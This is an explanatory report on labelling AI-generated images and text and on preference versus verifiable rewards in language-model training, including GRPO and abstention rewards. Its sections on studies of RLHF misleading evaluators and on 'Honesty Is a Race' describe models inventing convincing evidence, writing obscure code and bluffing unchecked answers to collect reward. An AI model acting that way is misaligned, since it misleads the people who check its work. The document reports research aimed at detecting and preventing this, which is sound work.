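A region label marks the part of a picture that a model generated. This works well for inpainting, which leaves the measured pixels unchanged. It works poorly for super-resolution, because almost every pixel mixes measured and generated information, so the label would cover the whole picture. If the software knows the forward operator, it can give a finer label by computing the null-space part of its output and displaying that separately. For an output of (8, 2), that part is (3, −3). The software can do this without the true image, but the display doesn't show whether the generated detail is right.

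In text, a label can show whether a source supports a single statement. Such a label comes closer to indicating fidelity, though sources can be wrong and unsupported statements can be true.

### Signed provenance metadata

Content Credentials are an industry standard for recording a file's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, develops the standard. Adobe compares the credentials to a "digital nutrition label", according to The Hacker News' *Google Pixel 10 Adds C2PA Support* (2025). They work in four steps:

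1. The camera or editing program writes a *manifest*, a list of statements about the file, such as that a camera captured it.
2. It computes a hash of the image data, a short code that would almost certainly change if any of the data changed, and adds the hash to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate links the key to a recognised program or device.
4. When another program that supports the standard edits the picture, it adds a new signed manifest that records the edit and refers back to the old one.

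To check a picture, a viewer's software recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. If both are valid, neither the image data nor the statements have changed since signing. But the statements are only as reliable as the program that signed them. The Pixel 10 therefore keeps its signing keys in a security chip, and Google issues certificates only after hardware checks confirm that the phone and camera app are genuine (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). Each key signs only one photograph, so nobody can link two pictures through a shared key.

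None of this guarantees that the scene was real. A phone pointed at a monitor would correctly sign the result as a camera capture.

### Watermarks

Metadata sits beside the pixels, so it is easy to lose. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels themselves. A simple version adds a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, multiplied by a small strength $a$. The detector multiplies each pixel by the matching value of the pattern and averages the products. In an unmarked picture they cancel out, apart from random variation. For $N$ pixels whose brightness typically varies by $\sigma$, the average for a marked picture lies about

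$$z = \frac{a\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations above zero. With $a = 1$, $\sigma = 30$ and a million pixels, $z$ is about 33, which leaves little doubt. Cropping the picture to 1% of its area leaves 10,000 pixels and a $z$ of about 3.3. A detector that required 4 standard deviations, to keep false alarms to about one in 30,000, would miss roughly three out of four such crops, even if it could line up the pattern correctly. Google's SynthID, which Lynch and Hanna mention as a possible complement to Content Credentials, uses trained networks instead of a fixed pattern.

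| What happens to the picture | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone crops it in a program that supports the standard | Survives, with the crop on record | Usually survives, but weaker |
| Someone crops it in another program | Disappears, or no longer matches the hash | Usually survives, but weaker |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Disappears | Often survives |
| A platform strips metadata from uploads | Disappears | Often survives |
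| Someone redraws it with another AI model | Disappears, unless that tool supports the standard | May not survive |

A watermark usually carries only a short code, which can't hold a history of edits, but software can use the code to look up a lost manifest in a database. The lack of a watermark or manifest doesn't show whether a picture was generated, because the picture may come from an ordinary camera, from a generator that adds neither, or from someone who removed them.

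### Phone cameras that add detail

Samsung's moon photographs show why a label on origin cannot establish whether a detail is correct. In 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos shrank a picture of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels and blurred it until almost no detail remained. According to Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake*, the user then turned off the lights and photographed the picture with a Samsung phone's Space Zoom. The resulting photograph showed a detailed moon. IFLScience's *Redditor Accuses Samsung Of Faking Its Space Zoom Moon Shots* quotes the user's conclusion that such images were neither outright fabrications nor "entirely genuine".

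Samsung (2023) then explained that at 25x zoom or higher, the camera merges more than ten frames to reduce noise. If its Scene Optimizer feature recognises the moon, a deep-learning "detail enhancement engine" works on the merged image. Samsung built the recognition model from images of the moon as seen from Earth, and it fails when clouds cover the moon. TechRadar's *Samsung denies that its S23 Ultra Space Zoom moon photos are fake* quotes a statement in which Samsung denied that the software overlays an image on the photograph. The denial is compatible with the Reddit test, since a network can add learned texture without pasting in a stored picture.

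The moon always turns nearly the same face to the Earth, so detail that the software adds to a photograph of the real moon may well be right. In a photograph of the monitor, the same detail is false because it wasn't on the screen. The label "AI added detail" would be accurate in both cases. Samsung's account describes how to switch Scene Optimizer off but doesn't mention a mark on the finished photograph.

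Two years later, Google labelled the output of a more openly generative feature, Pro Res Zoom on the Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL. It reaches 100x and uses the first diffusion model to run in the Pixel Camera app, according to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, which recommends it for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks. A hands-on review, *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*, reports that the phone labels the results "edited with AI tools". If the software detects a person, it enhances only the rest of the image.

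The phone also saves the enhanced version alongside the original. This helps more than the wording of the label, because a viewer with both files can compare them and see which feathers or window frames appeared only after enhancement. Someone who receives only the enhanced file can learn from the label that a model was involved, but not which parts of the image it changed.

Lynch and Hanna explain that Google signs ordinary photographs too. Pixel Camera attaches credentials to every JPEG it captures. Google Photos adds them whenever a picture is edited with AI, but after other edits it adds them only if the picture already had credentials. The aim is to classify media by whether they carry verifiable proof of how they were made, rather than as "AI" or "not AI".

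### AI-enhanced video in court

In *State of Washington v. Puloka*, everyone knew that AI had altered a video, but that did not make it usable. The state had charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder over a 2021 shooting. A bystander had filmed the shooting on a smartphone, and the unaltered ten-second video was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. The defence also wanted to show the jury a sharper version, which its expert had made with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*.

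The judge refused to admit the video on 29 March 2024, after a hearing under the Frye test, which asks whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts a new technique. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence* explains that the judge took the relevant community to be forensic video analysts, who had not accepted the Topaz software, although film-makers use it widely. The model also altered pixels by opaque methods that had not been validated or peer reviewed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge's AI Video Rejection Evokes Broader Tech Evidence Issues*, the judge feared "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about the model's reliability.

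A tool label would have answered none of these objections. The jury would have needed to know which details the phone had recorded, which a region label or a comparison with the original could show. It would also have needed to know how often the software's additions were right, which only tests against known footage could show. The ruling came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts, but it let the jury see the original video and excluded the generated detail.

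### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires labelling in many cases. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the outputs in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Organisations that use such systems must label deepfakes and certain AI-generated text. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

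The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026).

Enhancement may escape the duty altogether. The law exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing, as well as systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. In its guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) gives examples on both sides:

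| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Sharpening or noise reduction for clarity | Face replacement or substantial facial modification |
| Filling in pixels for clarity or to change the aspect ratio | Adding, removing or replacing objects or people in a way that changes the meaning |
| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Changing a person's skin colour or body shape |
| Technical processing or reconstruction of medical images within medical devices | Composites that change how people, objects or events appear |
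| Correcting grammar, translating | Summarising, or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |

The test is whether the change affects the content's meaning, style or intent. For generated detail, the answer can depend on what was really there, which the provider doesn't know. If software sharpens a smudged house number into a clear 8, it has merely improved the clarity if the real number is 8, but it has changed the meaning if the real number is 3.

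The guidelines also state that standard editing "does not involve generating new content". By that wording, a diffusion model that invents plumage for a distant bird does more than standard editing. Its provider could still argue that the exception for insubstantial alterations applies because the picture's meaning has not changed. Pro Res Zoom may or may not qualify for an exception, so Google's label may go further than the law requires. The medical example is also ambiguous, because it names reconstruction but illustrates it with annotations such as contours and heatmaps. If it covers learned MRI reconstruction, the scan from which a network erased a cyst would not need a mark.

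AI-sharpened pictures of suspects and law-enforcement officers circulated online in 2025 and 2026. Under Article 50, a private person who posts one has no duty to label it, because the Act excludes purely personal, non-professional use. The Commission's examples of such use include deepfakes that individuals share on social media. The provider of the tool must still mark the picture if the sharpening substantially modifies the face. But the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks, so the first upload could strip the metadata. A mark that survives may still go unnoticed, because it only has to be readable by software and viewers have to choose to check it.

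### Sources and support labels in text

A machine-readable mark on an AI-written answer covers the whole text, false sentences and true ones alike. Readers who want to know what to believe need something more specific. One approach attaches a source to each sentence. Another splits the answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, has a second model judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and highlights the claims without support. (A similar check can supply a training reward.)

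Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the citations in answers from four generative search engines. They measured citation recall, the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany. If two of an answer's four sentences are fully supported, its recall is 50%, regardless of how many links it contains.

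Citation recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%, so about a quarter of the links looked like evidence for a sentence without supporting it. The engines with better citations tended to score lower for fluency and perceived usefulness, so a system trained on users' impressions alone could have learned to cite less accurately. With only four engines, this is weak evidence of a general conflict between citation accuracy and perceived quality, and current systems may cite far better than those of 2023.

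### Whether labels change belief

Labelling some AI-generated content also changes how people should judge unlabelled content. Suppose half of the pictures on a website are AI-generated and 60% of those are labelled. Of every 100 pictures, 30 have a label, and 20 of the other 70 are AI-generated. The chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated is therefore 29%, down from 50% without labels. A viewer who assumed that no unlabelled picture was AI-generated would be wrong about those 20. If only 10% of the AI-generated pictures were labelled, the chance would be 47%, so a missing label would be very weak evidence that a picture was not AI-generated.

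Putting warnings on some false content can make people trust unlabelled content more, which psychologists call the *implied truth effect*. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people news headlines. For some participants, some of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers had disputed them. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those headlines, but these participants rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern when participants chose which headlines they would consider sharing. When some true headlines were marked as verified, the effect reversed slightly.

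Lynch and Hanna cite this effect as the reason Google decided to sign ordinary photographs as well as AI-edited ones. The second experiment supports marking both kinds of content, but only indirectly, because its labels showed fact-checkers' conclusions about truth, while Content Credentials show origin.

Readers treat a label about a text's origin as evidence about its accuracy. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested this with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines and participants' willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the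 whole of each labelled headline without human supervision.

An origin label can thus somewhat reduce trust in accurate content. On an enhanced photograph, it might lead viewers to doubt the parts the camera recorded as well as the detail the model added. Headlines are a poor guide to the size of this effect because readers have no original to compare them with, while Pixel 10 owners can compare two versions of a photograph.

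## Replacing preference reward with verifiable reward

A label can change how readers treat an answer, but not what the model writes. To change that, a developer has to change the training, which in reinforcement learning means changing the reward. Developers have mostly trained chat models with preference rewards, but since 2024 they have also used verifiable rewards, mainly for mathematics and code.

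### Fitting and maximising a preference reward

The model behind a preference reward, called a *reward model*, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to give each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big),$$

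where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over all the pairs, with $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one.

In the earlier example of 17 × 24, suppose three out of four people prefer the confident 418 to a correct but awkwardly written 408. The best fit scores 418 higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The formula has no term for correctness.

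The language model, written as a distribution $\pi$ over answers, then learns to maximise the score minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The penalty grows as the model's answers become less typical of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy from before this stage of training. It discourages the model from drifting into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The ideal solution is

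$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

If the reference model answers 408 with 70% probability and 418 with 30%, the score gap of $\ln 3$ multiplies the odds of 418 by $3^{1/\beta}$. The probability of this wrong answer rises to 56% at $\beta = 1$ and to 79% at $\beta = 0.5$. Raising $\beta$ moves it back toward 30% but never below, because the penalty only keeps the model close to the reference model, whether or not the reference model is correct.

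Human judgements can also be unreliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators from preference data reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those verdicts concern values, so they indicate little about arithmetic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) addresses correctness, identifying a bias in people's labels that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreeing with the user over being right.

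### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a reading task, a Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model that imitated human judgements of such arguments, and another with votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models.

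A second model wrote Python programs. There were too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests when judging programs.

Evaluators then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. The 35 evaluators in the reading task had the passage and three minutes per answer. The 10 students in the programming task had ten minutes and could run the code. Correctness barely rose in any version, but approval did:

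| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators' error rate ended up higher than chance. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow.

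A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, considerably weakened these findings. It found that the training code cut the reading passages so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the examples to lack the information needed to answer. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

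They then reran the Chatbot Arena version and gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer Llama model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, although the reward was still a preference reward. When they used the new model but cut the passage as before, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

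Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study, but they found that the code also cut short about 30% of the programming problems. The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that such cuts are common in training software and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to read it.

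The two sets of results are compatible, because training can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate when the judge can't check the facts, but a preference reward may improve accuracy a great deal when it can. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary preference training. The programming result is also evidence about an incomplete check, since its reward came from tests rather than a model of people's preferences.

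In another comparison, Wen and colleagues kept the same tasks and starting models but rewarded true correctness. Correctness increased, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than with the earlier reward. On the reading task, many evaluators said they were unsure, because the reward covered only the choice of answer and the supporting arguments were unconvincing. This is close to a direct test of replacing one reward with the other, but it covered only 160 questions and probably used the same shortened passages.

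### Rewards from a checker

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. RLVR keeps the objective above but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* applied it to mathematics and to instructions whose completion a program can check. Similar methods already existed, including some that trained models on feedback from running their code.

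In the multiplication example, a reward of 1 for 408 and 0 for 418 would raise the probability of the right answer from 70% to about 95% at $\beta = 0.5$. The KL penalty still keeps the model close to its reference model, but the reward now favours the correct answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied the method on a large scale. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. However, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the last stage of training for DeepSeek-R1 itself added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, which can't be checked against an answer key.

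Several kinds of check can supply the reward:

- An exact-answer check compares the final answer with a stored one. It ignores the working.
- A software test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.
- A proof checker verifies every step of a proof in a formal language. It can't tell whether the formal statement matches the question that someone meant to ask.
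- A comparison with a reference document measures how well an answer agrees with a trusted text. One such measure is the F1 score, based on the words they share, which Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, lists alongside tests and exact matches.

Checks sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding the final answer does not ensure sound reasoning behind it.

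### One training step

Many RLVR systems use *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the checker gives each a reward $R_i$. The algorithm then converts each reward to an *advantage*, which measures how much better that answer did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}.$$

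PPO, the older algorithm that *Tulu 3* used, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

Suppose the model writes four answers to 17 × 24, and the checker gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The last two columns show what might happen if the rewards came from a preference model.

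| Answer | Verifiable reward | Advantage | Preference reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408, with almost no explanation | 1 | +1 | 0.2 | −1.18 |
| 418, confident and neatly laid out | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | +1.57 |
| 398, muddled | 0 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.39 |
| 408, clearly explained | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The update makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The confidently stated answer of 418 gains the most probability with the preference model but loses probability with the checker, however persuasive it is.

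To keep each step small, the algorithm limits how far a token's probability can move. Let $\rho$ be the token's new probability divided by its old one. The algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

so with $\epsilon = 0.2$ there is no further benefit in raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one step. Many versions also include the KL penalty.

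If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

### Measured gains

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with their base models, using the same prompts and sampling settings. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The strongest mathematics models led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems.

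They also trained 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 mathematics problems. In one run, accuracy on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, though this doesn't measure how well the improvement carried over to new problems. Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results on new problems.

Some of these gains may come from learning to present answers properly, since the starting models had no worked examples in their prompts and often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses. The comparisons also measure RLVR against no reinforcement learning, not against preference training. A preference reward raised accuracy by 23 points in the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, so these comparisons can't show how much of the gain depends on having a checker.

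### New ability or better odds

RLVR might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only make it more likely to find solutions it could already produce. Yue and colleagues tested this using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

The number of attempts allowed per problem can change which model scores higher. Suppose a starting model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the trained model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 50% and the starting model 2%. With 256 attempts, the trained model still scores 50%, but the starting model scores about 99%.

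Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal on all their benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The starting model could also solve almost all the AIME24 problems that the trained model could. The researchers concluded that current RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

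Lucky guesses could explain part of the result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer to a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind rare successes. On AIME24, the starting model produced at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. Six is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by guessing.

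Adding a small KL penalty did not preserve the wider range. It left accuracy at one attempt about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. Imitating a stronger model did help. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat the original at every number of attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of this diagnosis but does not treat the limit as permanent. It points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, the model has nothing to reinforce, so the problems that most need new reasoning provide no signal. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer. The paper argues that training needs outside structure to make such problems learnable, and proposes a curriculum.

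Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts the starting model is allowed. A solution that appears once in a million attempts is within that model's range but too rare to be of practical use. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 during training helped slightly. They left open whether much larger training runs would overtake the starting model.

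Making a correct answer more likely improves fidelity for someone who asks a question once, whether or not the ability is new. The narrower range matters more when a checker can pick the one correct answer out of hundreds.

### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be accurate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

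One of the three competing explanations in the review is that the limit on each update favours what the model already tends to do. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, but one with a probability of 0.1 gets no further push beyond 0.12. Random rewards cancel out on average, but this asymmetry could still strengthen common tokens. That could help Qwen2.5-Math because it often reasons by writing code, which is useful in mathematics.

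Another explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the usual test procedure probably underestimates the model's accuracy before training, which makes any gain look larger. The gains were marginal when the experiment was repeated on a version of the model already trained to follow instructions.

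The remaining explanation is the strength of the starting model. Supporters of this explanation calculate that the update limit has too small an effect to matter, and they report gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data do not overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That is a reasonable defence of the training data, but the model may still have seen the test problems.

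*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to study what a model can already do. It replaced the questions with random tokens, either alone or alongside an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Training had sharply different effects in the two cases, even though the rewards did not depend on correctness in either. The paper attributes the difference to the instruction, which can prompt useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforce. The same pattern appeared in three model families, OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama.

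A higher score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the checker, unless the study includes a random-reward control or uses problems newer than the model. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the AIME 2025 problems, and only correct rewards produced stable gains on a benchmark free of leaked problems.

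## Rewarding factual answers and abstention

Training with an exact-answer check can make a model more likely to answer 408 to 17 × 24, because the model already gives that answer some of the time. But a model that never learned someone's birthday can only guess or say "I don't know". The check gives no reward for either a wrong date or "I don't know", so guessing carries no penalty and will occasionally earn a reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive helps false answers persist through training. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

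### When a guess pays

Let $q$ be the chance that the model's best guess is right. If a right answer pays 1 and everything else pays 0, guessing earns $q$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$, the guess earns

$$q - (1 - q)\,c,$$

which is above zero only when $q > c/(1 + c)$. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. The formula goes back to work by Chow in 1970 on when a recognition system should decline to answer. For the two-pixel camera, a sharp guess is right half the time, so it is worth making only if an error costs less than a right answer earns.

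Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains false details. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still carries no penalty when the search finds nothing.

They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty is 3 and abstain when it is 9, so one model could do well at every setting. Their argument describes what a rational test-taker would do, but training changes a model in small steps and may not produce that behaviour.

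### A reward for responses without errors

Most requests call for more than a single date or number. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, extend a correct-or-not reward to whole responses by checking them against web pages. They call it a binary retrieval-augmented reward. It works as follows:

1. Before training, they select real user requests that call for checkable facts, and store up to ten relevant web pages for each.
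2. During training, the model writes a response, and a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the response with the passages and looks for contradictions.
4. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.

The rest is GRPO with a KL penalty. A response with even one false claim loses the whole reward, so every doubtful claim is a risk. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being right, a response with 30 claims would have a 21% chance of being free of errors, and one with 14 claims would have a 49% chance.

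Chen and colleagues trained the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B and compared the reward with four alternatives. Two were supervised fine-tuning on the most factual of eight responses and DPO on pairs of responses that differed in factuality. The other two used reinforcement learning, one with a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward and the other with VeriScore, the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a language model to approximate human preference.

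| Training | False claims in long responses | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward cut the rate of false claims in long responses by a relative 39.3%. (The paper's introduction gives the long-form rates as 76.2% and 45.8%, but its results table shows that these are for biographies alone.) The AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for VeriScore. In long responses, the binary reward's lead over VeriScore was 3 points for this model and 9 points for the smaller one. The quality rating, the closest of these to a preference reward, made long responses less accurate.

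The claims the trained model left out were mostly false. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The evaluation used different models from the training reward to extract and check claims, so the gain is unlikely to come only from exploiting quirks of Qwen3-32B.

For short questions, the test prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when unsure. After training, the model did so on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and correct ones from about 49% to 44%. The training would benefit a GPQA user if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. When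 the prompt required an answer, accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so the training had not reduced the model's factual knowledge.

Making a reward binary is not enough by itself. Chen and colleagues also turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 0.5, but the reward still depended on writing style, and it lowered quality. When the same Qwen3-32B checker rated factuality from 0 to 10, training exploited the checker's bias towards certain styles.

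### Paying for a claim that nobody checks

The binary scheme rewards "I don't know" without checking whether the model lacks the answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study rewards that give credit for unchecked claims in *Honesty Is a Race*, and try to predict when such rewards teach a model to bluff.

In one of their tasks, the model reads a Python function and decides whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails. A program can test that input, and a valid one pays $r$. No test can prove that a function is correct, so the answer "correct" pays $b$ without a check. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the model's rate of finding valid inputs. The honest attempt earns more on average if

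$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1.$$

GRPO turns this comparison into a direction of training. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ answers in a group are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts. The expected advantages, here without the division by the standard deviation, are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b),$$

so every group that contains both kinds of answer favours the same side. One of their models, a 3-billion-parameter coding model, had $p = 0.735$. With $b = 0.3$, a valid input must pay more than 0.41.

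Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, which covered logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. They count a run as collapsed if the model ends up giving the honest answer at most 20% of the time. No run with a ratio above 1 ended that way, and most runs well below 1 did. These are the results for two code models, with the share of buggy functions that each called buggy and the share of correct functions that it called correct:

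| $pr/b$ | Coding model: buggy | Coding model: correct | Phi-3.5-mini: buggy | Phi-3.5-mini: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

Raising the ratio helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct functions buggy. Training on buggy functions makes a model more likely to answer "buggy" for correct functions too, and Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements taken before training that this effect would dominate above a ratio of about 2.2. Conversely, early in training, learning to accept correct functions also makes the model accept buggy ones. At a ratio of 1.25, the coding model's detection of bugs fell to zero before it began to recover. The range of useful ratios for code is therefore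 narrow, though each code result comes from a single run.

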